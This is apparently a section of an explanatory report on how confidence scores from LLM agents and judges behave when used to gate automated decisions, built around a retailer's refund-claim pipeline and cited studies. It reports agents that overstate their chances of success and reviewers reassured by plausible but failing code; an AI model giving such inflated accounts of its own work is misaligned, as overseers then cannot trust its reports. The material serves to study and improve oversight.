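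The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. If both misread the date on the receipt in the same way, the second will approve the rejection. And if the second model reports its own confidence, a program still needs a threshold for that number. The retailer would have to set the threshold using labelled cases, as Jung and colleagues did in *Trust or Escalate*.

Reading the reasoning would also become less useful if models solved more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A second model would then have little to judge besides the answer, unless it worked through the claim itself from the order record, which would take roughly as much computation as a second attempt.

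## What happens to confidence over long tasks and between components?

Deciding a refund claim can take many steps. An agent might find the order, read the receipt, look up the return rules, calculate the amount and call the payment service, and each step relies on the ones before it. The retailer cares whether the whole claim is decided correctly. It can ask the agent to estimate this directly or work it out from the confidence in each step. Either way, the estimate has to reach the program that acts on it, and components often fail to pass on uncertainty.

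### Asking an agent whether it will succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate their chances on programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks, a random sample from SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can fix or extend real software. A typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the task, then estimated the probability of success in one of four ways:

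- **Before the attempt**, it read the task and the existing code but could not run anything.
- **During the attempt**, it saw the work so far, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through.
- **After the attempt**, it reviewed the finished change and judged whether it was correct.
- **In a bug hunt**, it saw the same finished change, but its instructions were to look for faults before giving an estimate.

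| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
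| Calibration error after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after bug hunt | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Every average estimate in the table is far above the true success rate. A gate that accepted finished work when the estimate was 0.7 or above would have let through 72% of the failed attempts after an ordinary review and 45% after a bug hunt.

All three models were slightly better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success before starting than in an ordinary review afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change reassures the reviewer because it looks plausible. For example, an agent asked to add a dark-mode option to a web browser initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the change failed. The pattern may be due to chance,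 since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

The bug hunt gave the best calibration for every model, but it cost $0.52 per task, about twice the $0.23 for an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work, so it didn't help tell them apart. Adjusting the ordinary reviews to match actual results cut that model's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the adjusted estimates are probably all close to 35%, much like the flat score for refund claims. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt lowered estimates more for failed work than for successful work, though neither difference was statistically significant.

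Estimates made during the task were a poor basis for stopping early. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17% as its attempts progressed, ending below its true success rate. It fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded than on those that failed. A program that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have been at least as likely to stop a successful attempt as a failed one.

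These models are about a year old, and newer ones solve more tasks. If a model now solves 75% of the tasks, an average estimate of 75% is no longer overconfident, but the model may be no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

### Is the confidence better than counting steps?

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had GPT-5.1 state its confidence at every step of 300 tasks, 100 of each of three kinds: buying products in a simulated shop (WebShop), doing household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and using copies of real websites (REAL). The model's confidence exceeded its success rate on all three kinds, and on two modified versions of the tests. The calibration errors, between 0.24 and 0.66, were too large to treat its stated confidence as a probability of success.

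They could still have been useful for ranking. Matsnev multiplied the confidence from every step to get a score for the whole attempt, then compared it with a score that used only the number of steps. Each range below covers three versions of the prompt.

| | AUROC of multiplied confidence | AUROC of 1 ÷ number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.78–0.88 | 0.74–0.84 |
| ALFWorld | 0.90–0.96 | 0.96–0.99 |
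| REAL | 0.46–0.66 | 0.38–0.53 |

The multiplied score did very well on ALFWorld, but counting steps did better. Even random numbers between 0 and 1, multiplied in the same way, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. (The paper defines its score as a geometric mean, but the results for random numbers fit a plain product.) A failing agent probably keeps trying until it runs out of steps, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller result, so its score is lower. The step count is of little use to a gate, because the final count is known only when the attempt is over.

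In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey that includes its own experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. They found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, although on WebShop it raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 over that baseline. They also found that combining results from all stages of a task could hide overconfidence that appeared only near the end. A retailer that checks its agent's calibration should therefore check early and late steps separately, and compare the confidence score with a simple step count.

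### Training an agent on how its attempts turn out

An agent can learn from its own results to make better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, each of those estimates earned a reward:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The reward for each step is one minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the attempt succeeded, 0 if it failed). A step with a confidence of 0.8 gets 0.96 after a success and 0.36 after a failure. Under this rule, an honest estimate gets the highest reward on average. The method needs no labels for individual steps, which suits tasks with many valid routes to the goal.

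The agent trained on ALFWorld, making six attempts at each task. Hathidara tested four variations of the reward, so the results after training are reported as ranges.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |
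| Success rate if the agent attempts only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence | 36% | 35–36% |

The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks because, as Hathidara points out, much of it came from learning the base rate, the share of all steps that belonged to successful attempts. That share was only about 6%, because failed attempts went on much longer, so an agent that always reported 6% confidence would have had a calibration error near zero. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

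The gain in AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned something useful. The agent mostly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In one check before training, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first estimate had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But it didn't get reliably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. On TextWorld, another text game, this did improve by 0.07 over the first three steps.

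Such training might help the retailer send difficult claims to an employee before the agent spends much time on them. The ALFWorld results suggest it wouldn't help a program decide whether to abandon an attempt and restart the same claim. The last row of the table also shows that, after seeing the first few steps of each task, the trained agent was no better at choosing which half of the tasks to take on.

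### Ten steps at 0.95

The retailer could instead calculate the chance of success from the confidence in each step. Suppose a claim takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent and any single error spoils the result, the chance that the whole claim is right is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A gate that checked each step against a threshold of 0.9 would pass all ten steps, yet 40% of claims would go wrong. To be 95% sure that a whole claim is handled correctly, the retailer would need each step to be right about 99.5% of the time.

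Errors in a real agent are rarely independent. In each row of this table, every step is still right 95% of the time on the first try.

| How the errors behave | Chance that the whole claim is right |
|---|---|
| They never fall on the same claim | 0.50 |
| They are independent | 0.60 |
| On 3% of claims, one misunderstanding makes every step wrong, and other errors are independent | 0.79 |
| They are independent, and the agent notices and repairs 80% of them | 0.90 |
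| They always fall on the same claims | 0.95 |

An agent's confidence in each step can therefore be perfectly calibrated while its success rate on the whole task is anywhere from 50% to 95%, even if it never repairs a mistake. Lin and colleagues make the same point with two steps that depend on the same coin flip, so each has a 50% chance of success. If both steps succeed on heads, the whole task also has a 50% chance, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task always fails. Multiplying the two steps' probabilities gives 25% in both cases.

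For two steps, the exact probability depends on the correlation ρ between their results:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 0.95 probability of being correct and their correlation is 0.5, the probability that both are correct is 0.9025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.926. For tasks with more than two steps, the correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the probability that every step is correct.

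Multiplying the confidences for each step is always valid if each number is the probability that the step is right *given that all the earlier ones were right*. An agent can't easily estimate that, because it usually can't tell whether the earlier steps were right. What counts as a right step is also unclear. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order and reads it correctly, the reading is right in isolation but useless for the claim. Lin and colleagues consider calling a step right only if the task can still succeed afterwards. This definition fits the whole task better, but nobody can observe whether a step meets it while the agent is working.

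There is little evidence on how strongly errors cluster in practice. Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld, where they could check every step. Errors clustered in both models they tested, so multiplying the accuracy of each step underestimated success beyond the first few steps. In chains of questions, they found clustering in only one of four conditions, and barely in that one.

Clustered errors should make a multiplied estimate too *low*, which makes the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found more striking. If multiplying an agent's step scores gives a far too high result, clustering can't be the reason, and the retailer should suspect the scores themselves.

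### Errors that the agent can still repair

Agents often retry a failed search or change a plan, so an early mistake doesn't have to spoil the result. In the table, repairing 80% of errors raises the success rate from 60% to 90%. But an agent can only repair mistakes it notices, and an agent that has misunderstood the claim may check its work against the same misunderstanding.

Whether a mistake is reversible also affects when a gate should step in. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. They recommend comparing the expected result of stepping in now with the expected result of letting the agent continue:

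advantage of stepping in = expected value if someone steps in − expected value if the agent continues

Suppose an agent is about to make a payment based on a claim that has a 60% chance of being right. An error costs $100 and a review costs $5. Just before the payment, continuing without a review has an expected cost of $40, so a review that catches every error saves $35 on average. Just after an irreversible payment, the confidence is still 0.6, but the same review loses $5 because it can no longer prevent the error. A review gate just before the payment call is therefore worth more than one after every lookup.

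### What a tool call leaves out

An agent that is unsure which of two refund amounts is right still has to send one to the payment service. As in the receipt-date example, the amount looks as definite as it would if the agent had been sure. Shi and colleagues named this confidence laundering and explain why the next component can't recover the missing doubt.

They imagine an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case, it gives the queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The agent sends the top query either way, so the search tool receives the same text and can't tell a clear choice from a near tie. Any score the tool calculates from that text will also be the same.

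A later component can still catch the mistake if it has other information. For example, a program can compare the refund amount with the order record even if the agent's doubt was never recorded. This can also catch errors that the agent made with full confidence, which a perfect record of its doubt would not reveal. But the check can only cover facts the retailer has on record, which may not include whether a customer's complaint is reasonable.

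Shi and colleagues tested how much of a model's doubt is preserved in different kinds of handoff. They gave Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, 600 questions that needed a web search. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. They labelled the model as uncertain about a question if its answers had many different meanings. They then checked how well a separate predictor could recover this label from what the model passed on.

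| What the model passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of its doubts | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from its internal activity | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The predictor estimated how much the model's answers varied. It did best with the internal data, and only slightly better with the answer and score than with the answer alone. This variation doesn't measure whether the answers were right, because a model can give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

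The accuracy figures may also make the simpler handoffs look better than they are. By a strict definition in the paper, the model was uncertain about 77% to 82% of the questions, depending on their difficulty. If the labels in this test followed that definition, always predicting "uncertain" would have been right about 79% of the time, which is as accurate as the written description and more accurate than the score. The AUROC figures don't have this problem.

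### Is a single score enough?

Shi and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is too narrow because it leaves out the reason for the doubt, which is needed to choose the right response. They propose attaching part of the model's internal state to each handoff so the next model can use it directly.

Their experiment shows that a better score was available inside the model. The predictor that used internal data had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.667 for the other score. AUROC measures how well one score ranks cases, so this predictor also had to produce a single number for each question, and that number would have fitted in the same field as the other score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single number is too small to carry the doubt they measured. The strongest part of the argument is that the next component could use the richer data to choose the right response,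 but the experiment didn't test this.

A score also has practical advantages. It takes up a few characters, an auditor can read it in a log, and a company can use labelled cases to set a threshold for it. It can also pass between models from different vendors. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, by contrast, may need access to a model's internals and may need the two components to be compatible. They add that internal data is harder to interpret and should come with a readable summary if people need to inspect it.

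A second number can keep some of the reason for doubt without giving up these advantages. Matsnev asked agents for two scores at each step: confidence in the next action, and uncertainty about what the user wanted. When uncertainty was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask the user for more detail. Matsnev made half the tasks vague, for example by removing the colour from a shopping request or changing a household chore to "put a mug somewhere".

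Across five models, agents with the second score were much better at asking for clarification when they needed it. Matsnev measured this with F1, which combines the share of vague requests that the agent caught with the share of its questions that were necessary. On the household tasks, F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. Results varied widely between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 caught 83% of the vague requests, while GPT-5.1 caught about 10%.

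The extra instructions may have distracted the agents from their main task. The average success rate across all tests was 28.6% with the single score and 27.0% with the two scores, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

A sensible compromise for the refund pipeline would be to pass on the decision, a confidence and a reason from a short list, such as "unclear request", "missing record" or "conflicting evidence". A program can act on a category more easily than on a paragraph. The retailer can also measure how often claims in each category are wrong and set a separate threshold for each.

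### How doubt changes its meaning

Even if a score is passed on, the next component may misinterpret it. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) survey how uncertainty moves within a single model request, between software components, and out to people and organisations. They argue that failures often begin when the meaning of a score changes, even when the number stays the same. They name three such failures, all of which could happen to a refund claim.

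| Failure | What changes | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | How the next component interprets the score | Four of five repeated answers agree, so the system records 0.8. The next program reads this as an 80% chance of being right. |
| Object drift | What the score is about | The model is 95% sure that it read the receipt correctly. The payment program treats this as 95% confidence that the customer is owed a refund. |
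| Role mismatch | What the score is for | The retailer introduces a score to sort the employees' queue. A developer later uses it to approve payments. |

Role mismatch is easy to miss because the score may have worked well in its original use. Sorting a queue only requires good discrimination, while a payment gate that treats the score as a literal probability also needs it to be calibrated.

Doubt can also disappear over time. Suppose an agent guesses that a customer lives in Ireland and saves this in the customer's record without marking it as a guess. A month later, another agent reads "Ireland" and applies Irish consumer law. Xia and colleagues list saved data among the places where local doubt most often affects the whole system. Tests that follow only one task can't detect the problem, because the harm comes in a later task.

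The survey's remedy is to pass on a score's meaning along with its value. In the refund pipeline, a bare "0.95" could become "0.95, stated by the receipt reader, that the purchase date is correct, for sorting only". The next program could then refuse to use it for payments. Richer signals, such as a range of probabilities instead of one number, preserve more information but are harder to pass on because the receiving component must know how to use them. The survey gives no figures for how often these failures happen in deployed systems.

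### When the consumer is another model

A language model reads everything it receives, so phrases of doubt can influence what it does next, whereas an ordinary program ignores the wording of an answer unless it is written to look for certain phrases. Shi and colleagues found that in every model they tested, the receiving component was less overconfident when the handoff included a signal of uncertainty.

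A model that judges answers may mark an answer down for expressing honest doubt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a test called EMBER that checks whether phrases of certainty or doubt change a judge's verdict on an answer. These phrases influenced all the judges they tested, including GPT-4o. The judges tended to mark answers down for either kind of phrase, and more so for phrases of doubt. Those judges are now old, and newer ones may be less biased.

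If the retailer used such a judge to choose between two draft decisions, a correct draft that began "I think" might lose to a wrong one that sounded sure. To avoid this, the retailer could remove the hedges before the judge reads the drafts and record the confidence in a separate field for the gate.

Judges can also be good at comparing models but not at checking individual pieces of work. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro estimate the success of each other's work on 25 programming tasks. Both gave higher estimates to GPT's work, which succeeded more often in the main experiment. But their AUROCs for telling good work from bad were only between 0.39 and 0.57. A company could easily assume that a judge can find faults because it gives the stronger model higher estimates.

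In a debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Xia and colleagues describe systems in which each model attaches a confidence to its answer so that the others can weight it accordingly. In other systems, the models also list their assumptions and what remains uncertain. One early system, DebUnc, shared confidence between models either by stating it in the prompt or by adjusting how much attention they paid to each answer. Adjusting attention worked better, and the benefit grew as the confidence estimates became more reliable.

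Poor confidence estimates can do damage when a system combines several models' answers, because one overconfident model can outweigh many less confident ones. A standard way to combine independent opinions is to give each a weight of ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is its confidence. A "pay" answer at 0.99 gets a weight of 4.6, while a "reject" answer at 0.6 gets 0.41. The first would outweigh eleven of the second. If the retailer checked old claims and found that the confident model's answers at 0.99 were right only 80% of the time, its weight would fall to 1.4, and four "reject" answers at 0.6 could outvote it.

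The calculation also assumes that the models make independent errors. Lin and colleagues warn that models with similar training may agree because they share the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues found that even models from three different companies often agreed and were wrong. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. A gate that treated agreement as proof would have acted on twice as many tasks if it had used the predictions made before starting, and it would have been wrong far more often.

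## Why can a calibrated score fail once a system selects on it?

Calibration is an average over a particular set of cases. If the retailer finds that decisions at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, that rate holds for the claims it checked and the method it used to score them. A system that keeps only its highest-scoring answer draws on a different set of cases, as does one that sends only the hardest cases to a second model. The set also changes when customers send new kinds of claims or the vendor updates the model.

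### Picking the highest score

Some systems write several answers to a question, have a model score each one, and return the highest-scoring one. Zhuang and colleagues tried this with their 9-billion-parameter model as the scorer. Of the individual answers it scored between 80% and 90%, 92% were right. When the system returned the best-scoring of 32 candidates, only 78% of the returned answers in that range were right.

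Suppose a question is so hard that all 32 candidates are wrong, and the scorer gives a wrong answer more than 0.8 in 2% of cases. A system that writes one answer has a 2% chance of passing a wrong one through a gate at 0.8. For a system that writes 32, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 0.48

Now suppose the system receives 100 such questions and 100 easy ones. On the easy questions, every candidate is right and half of the candidates score above 0.8.

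| | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 50 | 2 | 96% |
| Best of 32 | 100 | 48 | 68% |

Adding candidates can yield at most 50 more right answers on the easy questions, while on the hard ones it keeps adding wrong answers that happen to score well. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate is often overestimated.

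Zhuang and colleagues calibrated the scores on individual answers, then had the system pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The scores overstated the accuracy of the picked answers in 111 of 113 combinations of a model that wrote answers and a model that scored them. The overstatement grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs where they varied that number.

A retry loop can have the same effect, even if no one thinks of it as selection. If the retailer's program asks the model again whenever a claim scores below the threshold, and acts on the first score that passes, allowing five independent tries raises the 2% chance to almost 10%. Repeated answers from one model often share a mistake, so the real increase is probably smaller.

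Gates that pass hard cases to a second step have a related problem. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, twelve models reasoned in writing only when their first answer had low confidence. For 11 of them, the answers reached this way were right less often than other answers with the same final confidence. A first score of 0.5 is evidence that the answer may be wrong, and a final score of 0.9 doesn't reflect it. The effect can reverse on tasks where a low first score marks the questions that reasoning helps most.

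### Calibrating the whole pipeline

The remedy, which Zhuang and colleagues call policy-aware calibration, is to calibrate on the answers the system returns rather than on the model's intermediate outputs. They run labelled cases through the complete pipeline, including any selection or routing, and fit the correction to the final answers.

For best-of-N systems, the correction also uses the average score of all the candidates and the number of candidates, which the winning score leaves out. A high average suggests an easy question. Among answers that the 9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy was 98% when the competing candidates also scored high, but 76% when they scored low. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that adjusting a score on its own can't add such information. For systems with a gate, Zhuang and colleagues group cases by their first score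 and fit a separate correction to each group.

Across 184 settings, average confidence with ordinary calibration ranged from 11.7 percentage points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it. With policy-aware calibration, it ranged from 2.7 points below to 2.1 points above. This table gives results for each kind of pipeline, with positive numbers for overconfidence.

| Pipeline | Ordinary calibration | Policy-aware calibration |
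|---|---|---|
| Return the best-scoring candidate | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Reason only when unsure | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Pass unsure cases to a larger model | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Pick the best candidate, then reason if unsure | +2.1 to +7.3 | −1.4 to +0.7 |

The method did less well on public records from another developer's system, where errors of up to 7.4 points remained. Corrections fitted on one dataset also left up to 6.1 points of overconfidence on others. The method therefore needs new labels when the task changes, and probably also when the number of candidates changes.

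Thresholds also need to be set on the answers the system selects. Zhuang and colleagues used a statistical test much like those described earlier to set thresholds that should have kept errors below 5%. When they ran the test on individual answers and then picked the best of 16, errors exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations. When they ran it on the picked answers, errors never exceeded the limit. On a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, the threshold based on individual answers accepted answers from the reasoning step that were wrong 28% of the time, while the threshold based on picked answers rejected every answer from that step.

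For the retailer, this means replaying its 2,000 old claims through the whole program, including retries, and comparing the scores that reach the gate with the correct decisions.

### Errors that nobody checks

Old claims become outdated, so the retailer keeps needing new labels. But employees see only the 200 claims a day that the gate escalates, so the retailer learns almost nothing about the 800 that pass. Complaints may reveal some claims that the program wrongly rejects, but customers won't complain about the ones it wrongly pays.

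Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision rule determines which outcomes people see. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that a gate is a milder case than the classic one, in which people select cases for reasons that the data don't record. The retailer knows exactly how its program selects claims. If the model is right on 60% of claims at 0.6, 70% at 0.7 and 80% at 0.8, the retailer could extend the trend and expect 95% at 0.95. But it can't test that expectation, because it has no labels above the threshold. If a misread supplier receipt always scored 0.95, the error would not show up in the trend.

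That work is about a different gate, which releases changes to an AI system without a live experiment if their offline test scores are high enough. Its remedy is to run the experiment anyway on a random fraction of the changes that would have skipped it. The retailer can do the same by sending a random 5% of its accepted claims to employees, which is 40 claims a day at a cost of $200.

Suppose 2% of accepted claims are wrong. The chance that n random audits contain no error at all is 0.98^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the retailer needs

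0.98^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.98) ≈ 149

If 149 audits found no errors, they would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. At 40 audits a day, this takes four days and costs about $750. Over the same four days, a 2% error rate would cost $6,400. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean checks, gives the same 2% limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to show that the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% after 500 trials without a failure.

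Finding one error is much easier than measuring the error rate. To estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the retailer would need about 750 audits (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01²), or 19 days' worth.

Mistakes by the auditors complicate this. If the auditors get 3% of claims wrong and the program is wrong on 2% of the claims it accepts, the two will disagree on about 4.9% of accepted claims, and most of those disagreements will be the auditors' errors. Having a second auditor check every disagreement would remove most of these false alarms for little money, since there would be only about two a day.

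Companies must pick cases to audit at random, or at least with known odds. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) advises them to record each case's probability of being chosen, so that they can weight the results correctly. Suppose in one day employees find that the model was wrong on 50 of the 200 escalated claims and on 1 of the 40 audited ones. Pooling the two groups gives an error rate of 51/240, or 21%. But each audited claim stands for 20 accepted ones, so the model was wrong on an estimated 50 + 20 = 70 of 1,000 claims, or 7%.

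The same work recommends a minimum audit rate for each segment, such as each language or type of task. Without one, a supplier that accounts for 2% of accepted claims would appear in about three of the 149 audits, so a serious problem with its receipts could easily go unnoticed.

An AI model can miss far more cases than it wrongly flags. In an audit of LinkedIn job postings, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compared a model's labels for remote work with those of people who read the postings blind. In the first 350 postings, the readers found 62 remote jobs that the model had missed and 8 postings that it had wrongly flagged as remote. The misses caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the results (90% interval: 58% to 99%). A company that checked only the flagged postings would have found the 8 wrong flags but none of the missed jobs.

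### Using confidence to choose what to check

A company that audits accepted claims at random can check the doubtful ones more often without losing the benefits of randomness. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligoric, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) introduces confidence-driven inference, a method for social scientists measuring something across a large set of texts. A model labels every text, and its confidence helps determine which texts people label too.

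The central idea is to take the model's labels and correct them with the human ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ model labels + Σ (human label − model label)/π]

The second sum covers only the texts that people checked, and π is each text's chance of being checked. Suppose the retailer wants to know what share of 1,000 claims deserves payment, and the model classifies 700 as deserving it. The retailer checks 5% of the 600 claims on which the model is most confident and 25% of the other 400, or 130 claims in all.

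- In the confident group, employees find one claim that the model wrongly wanted to pay. It stands for 20 claims, so the estimate falls by 20.
- In the other group, they find ten claims that the model wrongly wanted to pay and four it wrongly wanted to reject. Each stands for four claims, so the estimate falls by 40 and rises by 16.

The estimate is 700 − 20 − 40 + 16 = 656 claims, or 65.6%.

If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, errors will be just as common in the group that employees rarely check. The estimate will still be right on average, because each error they find there counts for 20 claims. But it will be less precise, because each additional error found there raises it by 20 claims. At a gate, by contrast, poor confidence leads directly to wrong payments.

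Gligoric and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals remain valid even when the model's labels are bad, and that their results are no less accurate than those based on human labels alone. In tests on the politeness, political stance and bias of texts, the method cut the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each case.

The method has two limits for a company with a gate. It requires every case to have some chance of being checked, but with an ordinary gate, cases above the threshold have none. It also estimates only an overall figure, so the retailer would learn how many claims its program gets wrong, but most of the affected customers would still have the wrong decision.

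### New kinds of cases

Audits also matter because the guarantees described earlier assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to decision models when that assumption fails. They set thresholds meant to keep errors below 10%, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding that limit, then tested the models on data with unfamiliar subjects, a different mix of right answers, or reworded options.

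When the score was the model's highest probability, errors exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. At most about three failures would have been expected if the data had not changed. A score that combined several warning signs, such as the probability the model gave to replies outside the permitted options, failed in 3 to 5 of the tests. The models were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may fail less often.

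A change in the mix of cases can make a score inaccurate even if the model assesses each case as well as before. Suppose 10% of refund claims are invalid, and decisions to pay with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, or odds of 19:1. Then fraud increases and 30% of claims are invalid, but valid and invalid claims each look the same as before. The overall odds that a claim is valid fall from 9:1 to 7:3, a drop by a factor of 3.9. The odds behind the 0.95 score fall by the same factor, to 4.9:1, so these decisions are now right only 83% of the time.

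The program could miss this if it watches only the confidence scores, because each score still looks normal. Saeed and colleagues found that a simple count of the model's decisions caught 95–99% of such changes that detectors based on confidence or on the content of the inputs missed. Their test compares the last 50 decisions with the usual mix. If the model normally rejects 10% of claims, it should reject about 5 in 50. Suppose it rejects 15:

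χ² = (15 − 5)²/5 + (35 − 45)²/45 = 22.2

The program should raise an alarm when this figure exceeds 3.84, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. The alarm means that the old calibration may no longer apply, but it doesn't show whether the decisions are wrong.

Recalibrating a score may not take many labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, reports that calibration degrades faster than accuracy when data change, and cites a finding that as few as 50 labelled examples restore most of the calibration. But 50 labels are too few to verify a low error rate. By the rule of three, 50 audits without an error would show only that the rate is probably below 6%.

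### Model updates under a fixed threshold

A vendor can change the scores by updating the model. To isolate this effect, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompt. They counted how many proposals dropped out of the top 30%, the relevant measure for a program that accepts that share.

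| Update | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores | Gap between sound and flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly chance | 39% | 26% | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% | 0.73 → 0.24 |

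Qwen and Gemma got better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, so many of the changes may have been improvements, though some may be random variation between runs. Mistral got much worse. Its new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific, sensible critique of each one. A program that read only the score would have kept running with almost no basis for its choices.

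Zhang and Yang recommend different remedies depending on how an update changes the scores. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the company can recalibrate them or move the threshold. If the order has changed, no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the company has to score its cases again. If nearly every case gets the same score, no threshold will work, and the company shouldn't use the new version for that task. They estimate that about 200 test calls on a fixed set of cases are enough to tell which change has occurred. The test has to use the kind of case the company handles, because the same Mistral update didn't collapse the scores when the model reviewed code.

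Larger commercial models can shift even more. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same papers. With one version of the prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap; Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The test covered only 24 papers, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

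In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), five updates to essay-grading models all changed how severely they marked, but in no consistent direction, even within one company's models. Qwen and Mistral both became more lenient in Zhang and Yang's tests, so it would be a mistake to plan for newer models being stricter.

Switching to a different model can require a very different threshold. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, trained several small models to decide when an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation. The best threshold was 0.60 for a Llama model, 0.24 for a Gemma model of about the same size, and 0.13 for a smaller Gemma. A developer who replaced the Llama model with either Gemma and kept the 0.60 threshold would suppress many useful hints.

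The retailer may not know about an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can switch to a new version without notice. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The study didn't measure confidence, but an unannounced update could change confidence scores too.

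One way to catch such changes is to replay a fixed set of cases and count how many get a different outcome. *RADE* (2026) defines this as

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

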